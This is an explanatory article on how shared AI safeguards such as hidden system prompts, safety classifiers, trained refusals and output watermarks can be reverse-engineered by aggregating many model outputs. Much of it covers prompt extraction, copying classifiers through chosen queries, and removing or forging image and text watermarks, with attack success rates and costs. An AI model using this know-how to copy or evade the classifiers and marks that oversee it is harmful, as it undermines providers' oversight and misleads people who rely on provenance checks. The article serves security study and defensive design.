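# Recovering shared safety mechanisms by aggregating many model outputs

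## What a shared safeguard is and what recovering it means

A shared safeguard is a protective mechanism that stays the same across many users, requests or copies of an AI model. Companies that offer language models to the public rely on several. One set of hidden instructions may apply to every customer of an app, one filter may check every conversation, and one secret key may mark every piece of generated text. Sharing a safeguard saves money and makes a system's behavior predictable, but it also means that many people can see many answers affected by the same hidden mechanism. Recovering the safeguard means working out what that mechanism is, exactly or approximately, from what the system lets an outsider see.

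### One request, several safeguards

Suppose a gardener asks the chat assistant on a garden shop's website which slug pellets are safe around a dog. Before the question reaches the model, the shop's software puts a block of text in front of it, with the assistant's name, the products to recommend and the subjects to avoid. These hidden instructions from the developer are called the system prompt, and the software adds the same ones to every visitor's question.

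A safety classifier is a model that judges whether to block an input or output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the one that the AI company Anthropic built against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already computes while processing the text. The probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a stronger check, which combines the probe with a separate language model trained for the job. Screening continues while the main model writes, so the classifier judges the answer together with the question. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, and it would almost certainly allow the one about slug pellets.

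The model can also refuse by itself. Developers use example answers and human feedback to train it to refuse certain requests. This trained refusal is stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, rather than in a separate component that an engineer could remove. If the gardener had asked how to poison the neighbor's dog, the model would probably have refused even if the shop's prompt never mentioned poison.

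The watermark acts last, during text generation. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one), and software then draws one. A watermark is a hidden statistical mark that the provider leaves by altering this step. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) describes the "red-green" family, in which the software uses a secret number, the watermark key, and the preceding tokens to sort the vocabulary into green and red tokens. It then slightly raises the scores of the green ones. A detector with the key counts the green tokens in a text and attributes the text to the model if there are more than chance would explain. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which also changes only the sampling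 and not the model's training.

Another safeguard, the canary string, does not affect the gardener's request. It is a distinctive marker whose later appearance reveals a leak or the use of marked data. A developer might put one in the system prompt and check outgoing answers for it.

Few products use all of these, but the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) treats combining them as normal practice, because one layer may work when another fails. Some are shared more widely than others. The shop's system prompt covers only that shop, while the trained refusal covers every app built on the same model and, if the developer has published the weights, every downloaded copy.

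### What an outsider can see

Text-only access means seeing a model's written answers but not its token probabilities or weights. Gloaguen and colleagues assume this level of access and also assume that the user cannot adjust settings such as the randomness of sampling, which they consider realistic for public deployments. Users usually notice when the system blocks an answer, so text-only access tends to include the classifier's yes-or-no verdict on each answer.

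Some programming interfaces have also exposed log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. A written answer shows only the tokens that were chosen, so an observer who sees only text can only estimate these probabilities by asking the same thing many times. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, point out that an earlier method of reconstructing prompts depended on log-probabilities and that many providers withhold them. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) list withholding them as one mitigation in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks and defenses from the US standards agency NIST, but caution that such limits can hamper legitimate uses.

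Access to the weights is the deepest level, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model has it. They can examine the model's internal activations and run it without the provider's classifier or watermark. But the weights do not contain the garden shop's system prompt, which is stored in the shop's software.

Security researchers more often speak of black-box, gray-box and white-box attacks, and the two sets of terms do not match. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system, and their black-box attacker may receive confidence scores as well as answers. A "black-box" result may therefore depend on log-probabilities that a given product never shows.

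### Exact copies, working copies and confirmed guesses

Exact recovery means obtaining the exact wording of the system prompt or the exact number used as the key. A neural network, such as a classifier, cannot be recovered exactly from its outputs alone. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) explains why for the common type of network it studies. If the weights and bias that feed a neuron are doubled and the weights that lead out of it are halved, the network's outputs do not change. Many different networks therefore give identical answers, and no number of queries can determine which one the provider runs.

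Functional recovery, the more realistic aim, means building a substitute that behaves like the hidden safeguard without matching its wording or parameters. Researchers call the substitute a surrogate when it is a model trained to imitate another system's answers or verdicts. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish copies that agree with the original on every possible input from copies that agree on most inputs of some chosen kind. Agreement on every input can be impractical to achieve. They constructed small networks that respond only to a tiny region of possible inputs and appear to do nothing until a query lands there. If each input value can take 256 levels, as in an ordinary digital image, copying such a network can require on the order of 256⁴ queries, or about four billion, even when it is only twelve units wide. These networks are deliberate worst cases, however, and the same researchers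 did extract working equivalents of two-layer networks from high-precision outputs.

For system prompts, a copy that works like the original may be enough. Zhang and colleagues call exact extraction "an overkill" for someone who wants to clone an app. In their test on the chat version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, their method reproduced 21.1% of hidden prompts word for word, and its reconstructions averaged 96.7 out of 100 for similarity in meaning to the originals. The similarity score is less impressive than it looks, because a baseline method with much less overlap in wording (11.1 against 56.8 on a standard scale) still scored 85.8. A score in the nineties is a good sign, but it does not show that the copied prompt would make an app behave like the original.

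The weakest form of recovery is confirming a guess. Gloaguen and colleagues built statistical tests that use only a model's text to detect whether it carries a watermark, and of which family, without finding the key. They note that this knowledge can help with later attempts to remove or forge the mark. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested whether a commercial service runs the model it advertises or an altered one. With about ten samples per prompt, their test had a median power of 77.4% across a range of alterations, meaning that it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. When they ran it on 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 gave answers distributed differently from those of the published weights. The test uses very few samples, but it requires a reference model to compare against, and somebody who faces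 an unknown system prompt usually has no candidate to test.

### Recovering a safeguard and getting past it

Vassilev and colleagues classify prompt extraction as a privacy breach. They classify jailbreaking, which means getting around the restrictions on a model's outputs, as a way to enable misuse. Either can happen without the other. If a visitor obtains the garden shop's entire system prompt, the model will still follow it. Conversely, a student who thoroughly rewrites a watermarked essay in their own words removes the watermark without learning anything about the key.

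Most figures on the strength of safeguards measure only whether people get past them. Cunningham and colleagues report that in more than 1,700 hours of attempts against their final classifier system, no participant found one strategy that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions. This is good evidence about bypass, but it leaves open how well an outsider could imitate the classifier from its verdicts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that attackers still get around safeguards at a high rate, which also leaves that question open because they may well do so without a copy of the safeguard.

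Recovery matters mainly because it can make the safeguard easier to bypass. Vassilev and colleagues observe that extracting a model is often a step toward another attack, since a person with a copy can study it at leisure.

### The argument in four premises

The worry about shared safeguards comes down to an argument with four premises.

1. The safeguard is constant.
2. Each output carries some information about it.
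3. That information accumulates over many outputs.
4. An approximate copy is enough to weaken the protection.

The argument needs all four, and each can fail while the others hold.

Constancy fails if the provider changes the safeguard faster than outsiders can learn it. Some changes come from ordinary maintenance. For example, Cunningham and colleagues replaced a pair of classifiers, one for inputs and one for outputs, with a single classifier that considers both together, and verdicts collected from the old pair would be a poor guide to the new design. A provider could also change the safeguard deliberately through per-instance randomization, which means drawing a new secret or choosing one at random for each request or output.

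Many outputs may carry almost no information about the safeguard. The advice about slug pellets reads the same whether or not the shop's prompt contains a rule about refunds, and a classifier that passes 1,999 exchanges in 2,000 mostly returns a predictable verdict. Some watermark designers have tried to remove this information entirely, with schemes that in theory leave the distribution of a model's answers unchanged, but Gloaguen and colleagues found practical versions easy to detect. In one family of schemes, the key has a fixed length, so a given prompt can produce only as many different answers as the key has starting positions. With enough queries, the answers begin to repeat, whereas an unmarked model would keep producing new ones.

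Combining many outputs tends to cancel their random variation and leave the constant part, but more outputs help only if they add information. When Zhang and colleagues went from 64 outputs per prompt to 256, the overlap in wording between reconstruction and original rose only from 56.8 to 57.7, and the similarity in meaning fell from 96.8 to 96.5. It is hard to tell why. The extra outputs may have contained no new information, or the reconstruction model, which had trained on 64 outputs at a time, may have been unable to use them.

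How useful an approximate copy is to an attacker depends on which inputs it gets wrong. Jagielski and colleagues argue that the more closely a copy matches the original, the more often inputs designed to fool the copy will also fool the original. But an attacker needs the copy to be right near the decision boundary, the line between what the classifier allows and what it blocks. A copy can match the classifier on nearly all everyday traffic and still be wrong there. If a system has several layers of safeguards, weakening one may not achieve much.

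### Keys and hidden designs

Cryptographers have dealt with a version of this problem since the age of the telegraph. In 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, was that a cipher system should remain secure even if the enemy steals it, so security should rest on the key alone. The third was that the key should be easy to change. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, concludes from these two rules that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and make them easy to replace.

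Hiding a design can still slow attackers down, since they first have to work out how the system operates. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) grant this in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, which compares the debates over openness in computer security and in AI, but they object to concealment as the main protection. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, go further, using a mathematical model of hackers who choose which systems to examine. Closed systems take more effort to examine, and malicious hackers are more willing to make that effort because they stand to gain more from a flaw. With enough hackers in the model, a malicious hacker is more likely to be the first to find the flaws in a closed system than in an open one. The proof relies on examination of open systems taking no effort for at least some well-meaning hackers. It also assumes that reported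 flaws get fixed, which is a safer assumption for ordinary software than for a tendency spread through an AI model's weights.

Kerckhoffs's test separates the safeguards fairly clearly. The watermark has a true key, so its method does not have to be secret, and Google DeepMind could describe SynthID-Text in the journal *Nature*. A canary string planted to catch leaks is close to a key, because the developer can easily replace it even when everyone knows the method.

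The secret in the system prompt is its entire text, not a key, and that text shapes every answer. According to a post on tianpan.co (2026), OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for software developers, advises against treating a system prompt as a secret or using it as a security control. Under that advice, the garden shop should write its prompt as if customers could read it, and keep passwords and access rules somewhere else.

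Safety classifiers and trained refusal are harder to categorize. Anthropic has published a good deal about how its classifiers work but keeps their weights private, which partly resembles Kerckhoffs's arrangement, with the weights as the key. But a key can be chosen at random and replaced with an unrelated one, while a classifier's boundary has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Its developer can retrain it and get entirely different weights, but if both versions work, they will block mostly the same requests.

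## How repeated outputs reveal a fixed secret

The third premise, that information accumulates over many outputs, is ordinary statistics in the simplest case. Suppose a machine prints numbers, each the sum of a fixed offset of 1 and random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. An onlooker learns almost nothing about the offset from one number, because the noise is typically much larger. But averaging many numbers tends to cancel the noise and leave the offset.

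### The averaging calculation

The speed of this cancellation follows from how variances add. Each number has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 100, so the sum of n independent numbers has a variance of 100n. Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves 100/n. The square root, 10/√n, is the standard error, the typical distance between the average and the true offset.

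| Numbers averaged | Standard error | Wrong guesses about whether the offset is 1 or 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 48% |
| 100 | 1 | 31% |
| 1,600 | 0.25 | 2.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | about 1 in 3.5 million |

The last column assumes that the noise follows a bell curve and that the onlooker picks whichever of the two values is closer to the average.

At this rate, each extra decimal place of precision takes 100 times as many numbers. Going from 1,600 numbers to 10,000 makes the standard error only two and a half times smaller, but it cuts wrong guesses between two candidates from one in 44 to one in 3.5 million. An attacker who already has a short list of possible secrets therefore needs far fewer numbers than one who has to measure the secret from scratch.

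A more sophisticated formula than the average would not help much here. Cayre, Fontaine and Furon (2005), in *Watermarking security part I*, derive the same rate for a constant mark added to many pieces of content. They use Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probability of the data depends on the unknown value. Fisher information adds up over independent observations and sets a lower bound on the squared error of any unbiased estimate. This bound is proportional to 1/n. In the example it is 100/n, which the plain average already reaches. Images suit this method because an attacker can average their pixels directly, as researchers did in later experiments.

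The calculation only works if the noise in each number is independent of the noise in the others. If just 1% of the noise's variance came from an error shared by all the numbers, the average would typically end up about 1 away from the true offset, and collecting more numbers would not bring it closer.

A language model's answers have much in common that does not come from its system prompt. Nearly all of a thousand replies about slug pellets will mention slugs, whatever the garden shop's system prompt contains. An outsider cannot subtract this common part unless they know how the model would have answered without the prompt. If the model's settings make it give the same reply every time, the outsider learns no more from a thousand copies than from one. Text also has no obvious average, so the outsider has to count something, such as how often a product name appears, and apply the calculation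 to the count.

### What many outputs can and cannot leak

Averaging is only one way to use outputs. To find limits that apply to every method, Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2024), in *The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics*, treat the secret and the output as random variables X and Y. A "channel" links them by giving the probability of each output for each possible secret. The observer knows these probabilities and sees n outputs, generated independently from the same secret.

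The global leakage, written ℒₙ, is a single number for how much n outputs reveal about the secret overall, taking every possible set of outputs into account. Taylor and colleagues require two things of any reasonable measure:

- ℒₙ ≤ ℒ∞ for every n
- ℒₙ → ℒ∞ as n grows

Here ℒ∞ is the amount of information in the secret, so it depends only on how probable each possible secret was to begin with. They also show that ℒₙ ≤ ℒₙ₊₁. Extra outputs never reduce the overall leakage because the observer can always ignore them.

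The best-known measure of this leakage is mutual information, the average reduction in the observer's uncertainty about the secret. It cannot exceed the secret's entropy, which is the observer's uncertainty before seeing any outputs. If a provider picks one of 1,024 equally likely keys, the entropy is 10 bits, so even a billion outputs cannot leak more than 10 bits about the key.

In an individual case, an extra output can still leave the observer less certain. Taylor and colleagues imagine a survey in which half the participants have a criminal record. To give participants deniability, the publisher flips each answer with probability 1/6. An observer who sees "No" for a participant can be 5/6 sure that it is true. If the publisher then releases a second, independently scrambled copy that shows "Yes" for the same participant, the observer is back to even odds. Taylor and colleagues therefore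 define a separate pointwise leakage for the particular outputs someone sees, and require only that it eventually approach its limit from below. On average, the second copy does help. Measured by mutual information, one copy leaks 0.35 bits of the one-bit secret and two copies leak 0.55. The second adds less than the first because part of what it reveals is already known.

If two possible secrets give every output the same probability, no number of outputs can distinguish them. Taylor and colleagues group such secrets together, so an observer can learn only which group contains the secret. Exact recovery is impossible in these cases, but this does little to protect the provider, because any member of the group would work equally well as a copy. The neural networks that Jagielski and colleagues described, which have different weights but give identical answers, form such a group.

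Secrets that behave almost alike are more common, and they determine how long recovery takes. The measure of closeness is the Chernoff information between two output distributions P₁ and P₂:

C(P₁, P₂) = −min log Σ P₁(y)^λ P₂(y)^(1−λ)

The sum runs over all outputs y, and the minimum is over λ between 0 and 1. For broad families of measures, Taylor and colleagues prove that the gap between ℒₙ and ℒ∞ eventually shrinks exponentially, at a rate of at least the smallest Chernoff information between any two distinguishable secrets. For mutual information, the rate equals this bound. In the survey, each additional copy eventually multiplies the gap by about 0.75.

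The garden shop would be a much slower case. Suppose two candidate prompts differ only in a rule about refunds, and one visitor in 1,000 asks about refunds. Even if the answers to those visitors fully reveal which prompt is in use, each randomly chosen conversation shrinks the gap by only 0.1%. The gap still shrinks exponentially, but halving it takes nearly 700 conversations.

These theorems are difficult to apply to a real language model, mainly because an outsider would need to know the channel, which is the probability of each answer under each possible system prompt. There are far too many answers and prompts to list. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) uses mutual information for language models, but it assumes that the property the attacker wants to learn varies independently from query to query, whereas here the same secret is behind every answer.

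### Security as a number of observations

Watermark researchers cared about accumulated outputs because a provider may mark millions of files with one key. Cayre and colleagues based their approach on Claude Shannon's theory of ciphers. They call a watermark perfectly secure if marked content carries no information about the key. Otherwise, its security level is the number of observations an attacker needs to find the key or estimate it accurately enough. Following Kerckhoffs, they assume the attacker knows everything about the method except the key.

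For a key K and a set of observations Oⁿ, the attacker's remaining uncertainty is

H(K | Oⁿ) = H(K) − I(K; Oⁿ)

where H(K) is the key's entropy and I(K; Oⁿ) is the mutual information. Shannon's unicity distance is the first n at which this uncertainty reaches zero, so that only one key fits the data. A rough floor comes from simple division. If outputs are independent once the key is fixed, n of them cannot leak more than n times what one leaks. A 128-bit key that leaks 0.01 bits per output therefore needs at least 12,800 outputs.

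Zhang and Li, in *On the Unicity Distance of Stego Key*, derive a similar lower bound for steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking files. They divide the key's entropy by each file's "hiding redundancy", the gap between how much message the file could hide and how much it does. A larger key or a smaller redundancy makes the attacker's job harder. They warn that the bound shows only this tendency and cannot be used to estimate how much data an attacker needs.

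The number of outputs an attacker needs depends heavily on what else the attacker can see. Cayre and colleagues calculate it for a simple scheme that overwrites some bits of a file with the bits of a hidden message. In their example, the content has 512 bits, the message has 64, and the key is the ordered list of the 64 positions that are overwritten.

If the attacker knows the hidden messages, each file rules out about half of the wrong positions for each message bit, so the unicity distance is about log₂ 512, or nine files. If the attacker has the unmarked originals instead, about six pairs reveal nearly all the positions, because comparing the files in each pair shows which bits changed. No number of pairs reveals the order of the positions, which accounts for roughly 296 of the key's approximately 570 bits of entropy. An attacker who knows only the positions can erase the messages but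 can't read them or write new ones.

An attacker who has only marked files, each carrying a fresh random message, learns nothing about the key, however many they collect. But if every file carries the same message, the bits at the key's positions stay constant across files while the others vary, so the attacker can identify those positions.

The repeated-message case fits poorly with the second premise, that each output carries some information about the safeguard. A single marked file looks completely random and reveals nothing about the key. Marked files leak information about the key only when compared, because they share the same message as well as the same key. Files that share an unknown message are not independent even when the key is fixed, so the division above does not apply. A provider who tests outputs one at a time could miss the leak.

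For spread-spectrum watermarks, which add faint secret patterns to the content, the security level is the number of patterns multiplied by the ratio of content power to watermark power. One pattern with a tenth of the content's amplitude gives a level of 100. In the averaging table, the standard error equals the offset in the row for 100, so the security level marks where an attacker's estimates start to become useful, which is before the attacker can be certain.

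Counting observations also leaves out the computation needed to use them. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so observations that fit only one of them are little help to an attacker who would have to try them all. Cayre, Fontaine and Furon (2005), in *Watermarking security part two*, therefore treat the computing power that practical estimators need as a separate question. Bas and Furon (2013), in *A New Measure of Watermarking Security*, argue that the earlier theory was too abstract and covered only the embedding of the mark, which is half of a watermarking scheme. They propose the "effective key length", which measures how hard it is for an attacker to gain access to the hidden channel. This seems closer to what a provider wants to know, because a forger does not always need the true key.

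### The security ratio

*Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) applies the observation count to AI image generators, which turn a seed, a long list of random numbers, into a picture. The schemes it studies place the watermark in the seed. If the seed has L numbers and an attacker needs N marked images to estimate a fixed key better than by guessing, the security ratio is η = N/L. For one model tested in the paper, L is 8,192, so a ratio of 1 would mean the attacker needs 8,192 images.

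Two existing schemes, Gaussian Shading and PRC, have a ratio of 1/L, so one image is enough. Both encrypt the hidden message but don't hide where it sits, so a forger can copy the encrypted message without being able to read it. Gaussian Shading's seeds look perfectly random when averaged over all keys and messages, but when one user's key and message are fixed, each number in the seed has the same sign in every image.

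Gesny and Giboulot's own scheme can reach an infinite ratio, which they call perfect security. They define the ratio only against a specific estimation method, in this case principal component analysis, which finds directions in which the data vary more or less than expected. Their watermark can be set so that no direction stands out, however many images the attacker collects. The proof does not cover methods that use other features of the data.

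They also explain that a provider might keep one key despite the risk because someone checking an image of unknown origin would not know which of many keys to use. Any scheme that changes its secret has this problem.

### Collecting answers and choosing questions

The attacks described so far use whatever outputs the attacker happens to get. In *Information Forensics and Security*, a review of 25 years of the field, Barni, Campisi and colleagues (2023) distinguish this danger from that of a public watermark detector, which lets an attacker submit content and learn from each verdict. Cayre and colleagues note that, for one common type of watermark, such testing takes about as many tries as the signal has samples. For known asymmetric schemes it takes about the square of that number, so a signal of 1,000 samples would require about a million tries instead of a thousand.

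Chosen questions can carry far more information than ordinary traffic. A yes-or-no verdict carries the most information, one bit, when the two answers are equally likely. For a classifier that flags only 0.05% of traffic, like the one Cunningham and colleagues tested, the verdict on a randomly chosen exchange carries at most 0.006 bits on average, about 1/160 of that maximum.

Computer scientists study this advantage in active learning, where the learner chooses which examples to have labeled. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with a classifier that labels numbers on a line, −1 below some threshold and +1 above it. A passive learner, which receives labeled points at random, needs on the order of 1/ε of them to reduce its error to ε. An active learner can query the midpoint of the remaining interval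 each time, halving it, and needs about log₂(1/ε) queries. For an error of one in 1,000, that is roughly 1,000 random points or 10 chosen ones. Ten is about the fewest that could work, because identifying one of 1,000 intervals takes about 10 bits and each label provides at most one.

A learner's query complexity, q(ε, δ), is the number of queries it needs to produce a copy whose error is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Chandrasekaran and colleagues observe that any active learner allowed to invent its own queries is also a model extraction attack, meaning a way to copy a model through its public interface. The attack has the same query complexity and chance of success as the learner, because the attacker simply runs the learning algorithm and uses the provider's answers as the labels. Every improvement in this kind of active learning therefore makes extraction more efficient too.

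In their experiments, they used 900 queries to copy a linear classifier with 64 inputs, which adds up weighted inputs and reports only the sign of the total. The queries cost $0.09 at Amazon's price at the time. Copying takes even fewer queries if the interface also reveals the weighted total, as some commercial services effectively did by returning confidence scores. Each answer then gives an equation, and 65 equations exactly determine the model's 64 weights and constant.

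Random errors in the verdicts force an attacker to make more queries but don't prevent recovery of the secret. The attacker can repeat each question and take the majority answer, which is again a form of averaging. If each answer is right 60% of the time, the majority of 101 independent answers is right about 98% of the time. With a more efficient method, Chandrasekaran and colleagues copied the 64-input classifier from verdicts that were wrong 40% of the time, using 36,546 queries that cost $3.65 in total.

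### What these results leave out for language models

The nine-cent figure does not estimate the cost of copying a modern safety classifier, because the formal result assumes that the attacker knows what type of model the provider runs. For a linear classifier, that leaves a short list of weights to find. An outsider rarely knows the full design of a commercial safety classifier, and an imitation with a different design may never match it exactly, however many verdicts the outsider collects.

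The attacker must also be able to query any point. Two inputs on a number line always have a midpoint, but no obvious sentence lies halfway between a question about slug pellets and one about poisoning a dog. Chandrasekaran and colleagues encounter a similar problem with more complicated classifiers, which convert each input into another mathematical space before judging it. An attacker may want to query a point in that space that no real input produces. This is likely to happen constantly with text, because a model turns sentences into long lists of numbers, and most such lists don't correspond to any sentence.

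The theory also assumes that each question receives one clear label, but a chat assistant's refusal may come from the classifier, the system prompt or the model's own training. If the classifier evaluates the question and answer together, as in the system that Cunningham and colleagues built, the outsider controls only the question, and the answer can change each time the model responds. A hidden system prompt fits the framework even less well, because the outsider receives paragraphs of text rather than labels.

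These gaps do not rule out extraction, but the query counts for simple classifiers no longer apply, so researchers have had to measure by experiment how many queries are needed for language-model classifiers. Agreement on ordinary traffic would be a poor measure of success, because a copy that never blocked anything would match such a classifier 99.95% of the time.

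## Recovering fixed watermarks by averaging outputs

Researchers have tested the averaging argument most directly on watermarks, because they can choose the key, generate as many marked outputs as they like and compare what they recover with the right answer. Some image watermarks also behave much like the machine that printed a fixed offset plus noise.

People may call a watermark "broken" for several reasons. Someone may have detected that a model marks its outputs, or worked out roughly which features of an output count as marked. Someone may have removed the mark, so that the provider's detector no longer recognizes the output, or forged it in content the provider never generated. Only working out which features count as marked recovers the secret, and people have removed and forged marks without doing so.

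### Marks that ignore the image and marks that adapt to it

Suppose the garden shop illustrates its catalog with an image generator, and the generator's provider marks every picture by adding the same faint pattern. A given pixel might become two steps brighter on the usual scale of 0 to 255, whether the picture shows a rose or a shed. Yang, Ci and colleagues (2024), in *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking*, call such marks content-agnostic. They write a marked image as

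x_w = x_∅ + δ_w

where x_∅ is the original image and δ_w is the pattern, which is the same for every original.

The average of many marked pictures is therefore the average of the originals plus the pattern. The originals average to a nearly featureless blur, and unmarked pictures from elsewhere average to a similar one, so the difference between the two averages is roughly the pattern. If a pixel's value varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 60, then averaging 5,000 marked and 5,000 unmarked pictures leaves a typical error of 60 × √(2/5,000), or 1.2 steps. That error is large compared with an offset of two steps, but a picture of 512 by 512 pixels has more than 260,000 pixels, and a detector combines evidence from all of them, so the estimate can still be good enough overall. If the mark is purely additive, an attacker who has an unmarked original does not need to average,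 because subtracting the original from its marked version leaves the pattern.

A content-adaptive watermark varies its position and strength to suit the picture. It might brighten pixels at the edge of a petal in one image and darken the same pixels in another, where they show a shadow. These changes tend to cancel when many images are averaged. The provider's secret is still constant, but it is a procedure for turning pictures into marks, and averaging the marks does not reveal that procedure.

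Instead of averaging outputs, an attacker could try to train a surrogate model that imitates the watermarking procedure. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's image watermark, lists the extraction of secrets among the threats to such a system and suggests that a provider may need marks that are hard to train a surrogate on. A mark that survives averaging may therefore still be vulnerable to this attack.

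### The 2024 averaging experiments

Yang and colleagues ran their attack on ten image watermarks and two audio ones. They varied the number of images averaged, from 5 to 5,000 in the most detailed tests. They then subtracted the extracted pattern from 100 marked images and ran each watermark's own detector. They had the unmarked originals in one condition and used unrelated pictures from ImageNet, a public collection, in the other.

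Five of the image watermarks were content-agnostic, and the attack defeated all five. Two of them, Tree-Ring and RAWatermark, give each image a score. Their AUC is the probability that a marked image scores higher than an unmarked one, and a detector that guesses has an AUC of 0.5. The attack lowered the AUC to 0.24 for Tree-Ring and 0.57 for RAWatermark. The other three watermarks hide a string of bits, and guessing gets half the bits right. After the attack, their detectors read 57% of the bits correctly for DwtDctSvd, 56% for Gaussian Shading and 24% for RoSteALS.

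The two results near 0.24 are far below chance, which suggests that the attack subtracted too much and left something like a negative of the mark. A provider who expected this attack could look for unusually low scores as well as high ones.

Averaging failed against the content-adaptive watermarks, including HiDDeN, RivaGAN and Stable Signature. Their detectors were still more than 95% accurate after the researchers had averaged enough images for the results to settle. When the researchers had the original images for HiDDeN, the extracted pattern shrank toward zero as they added more images, as expected if the marks cancel out.

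The attack removed marks better when it averaged fewer images. With its threshold set to flag 1% of unmarked images, Tree-Ring's detector still recognized 14% of marked images after the attack subtracted a pattern averaged from 5,000 images, but only 8% when the pattern was averaged from five. Yang and colleagues explain that an average of only a few images still contains remnants of the pictures, and subtracting these damages the image. Nearly all visible damage disappeared once they averaged more than 50 images with the originals available, or more than 100 without them. Gaussian Shading was an exception, because removing its strong pattern always damaged the image visibly. Since crude damage can also defeat a detector, removal rates are a poor guide to how much an attacker has learned.

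The forgery results are more informative. When the researchers added the extracted Tree-Ring pattern to unmarked images, the detector accepted every forgery, even when the pattern was averaged from only five images. The forgeries matched the true pattern slightly less closely than genuinely watermarked images did, but with patterns averaged from 500 images, the two groups overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them. A version of the attack tailored to Tree-Ring recovered the pattern almost exactly, with a ring structure nearly identical to the real one.

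Tree-Ring places a ring in the random noise from which an image generator starts. The watermark had withstood heavy compression and even attempts to regenerate the picture with another model. The researchers found that part of the ring passes through generation as a faint ripple in the pixels, much the same in every image. Tests of robustness against editing don't show whether someone could detect the watermark by combining many images.

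All these experiments assume that the attacker's collection carries one mark. Mixing three patterns raised Tree-Ring's AUC after the attack from below 0.2 to above 0.7, which is relevant to schemes that choose among keys at random. A provider may also mix marks for other reasons. For instance, Gowal and colleagues describe a hidden message in each image that can serve different models and users. Whether such messages protect against averaging depends on how much of the mark changes with them.

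### How a key shifts word choice

A red-green watermark changes how often certain tokens appear, which can be counted even though text has no pixels to average. It adds a fixed amount, δ, to the scores of the tokens that the key marks as green. Suppose the shop's assistant has written "Scatter the pellets" and would continue with "thinly" 10% of the time. If "thinly" is the only green candidate and δ is 2, its odds rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and its probability goes from 10% to 45%. The advice is still sensible, and no reader would notice the change.

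Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, give the standard test for an excess of green tokens:

z = (n − γL) / √(Lγ(1 − γ))

Here n is the number of green tokens, L is the length of the text in tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. In a text of 200 tokens with γ at one quarter, about 50 tokens would be green by chance. If the detector finds 80, z is 4.9, and a score that high would occur by chance in about one in two million texts.

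How hard it is for an outsider to recover the watermark depends mainly on how often the green list changes. In the simplest version, called Unigram, the list never changes, so green words are unusually common in everything the model writes. Other versions choose a new list at each step based on the previous one, three or four tokens, so an outsider has to learn many lists and rarely sees each one. This makes the watermark more secret but less robust, because editing one word also changes the lists for the words after it.

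*CHORD* (Fu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured both sides of this trade-off on images. Some image generators build a picture from tokens, much as a language model builds a sentence, so a red-green watermark works on them too. When the green list was fixed, an attacker with 500 images could tell green tokens from red with 99% accuracy. Using this knowledge to remove the watermark reduced the detector's AUC to 0.015.

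Five hundred images were enough to learn the watermark partly because each image contains 256 tokens. Together they hold 128,000 tokens, or about eight for each of the 16,384 entries in the generator's vocabulary. The watermark was also strong, widening the gap between green and red tokens' scores by 8, which multiplies a green token's odds relative to a red one by about 3,000. A weaker watermark would have taken more images to learn, but it would also have been harder for the provider to detect.

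Making the list depend on the exact preceding tokens hides the list better but makes the watermark fragile. Rotating a picture by five degrees changed 96% of its tokens, although it looked almost the same. CHORD, the scheme that Fu and colleagues propose, instead bases the list on a summary of the preceding 32 tokens that changes little under such edits. An attacker with 500 images inferred its rules with 54% accuracy, close to guessing, and the detector's AUC was still 0.943 after attempted removal. The same team designed both the watermark and the new attack used to infer its rules, so someone else may find a better attack. The comparison is still useful because it tests a fixed rule and a varying one on the same generator.

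### Stealing the rules of a text watermark

Jovanović and colleagues showed in 2024 that marked text could also leak information about a changing green list. Their method compares how often each token follows a given context in marked and ordinary text, and treats tokens unusually common in marked text as probably green. This produces a scoring rule that imitates the key without revealing it, which is a form of functional recovery.

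The attacker could see only the model's text, with no access to a detector or to unmarked answers from the same model. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, everything about the watermark except the key was assumed to be public. The main target was SelfHash, a version that uses the three preceding tokens and the candidate token itself, and that earlier work had considered safe. Collecting the answers cost less than $50 at ChatGPT's January 2024 prices, and more than 80% of the attacker's forged texts passed as genuine. On long texts, an ordinary paraphrasing program almost never removed the watermark, but the same program guided by the stolen rules succeeded more than 80% of the time.

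At the time, the researchers knew of no company that watermarked its language model's text, but this has changed. *Watermarking* (2026) describes an evaluation of SynthID-Text on about 20 million live responses from Google's Gemini, and Anthropic announced a watermark for Claude in August 2026. Methods for stealing watermarks have also improved.

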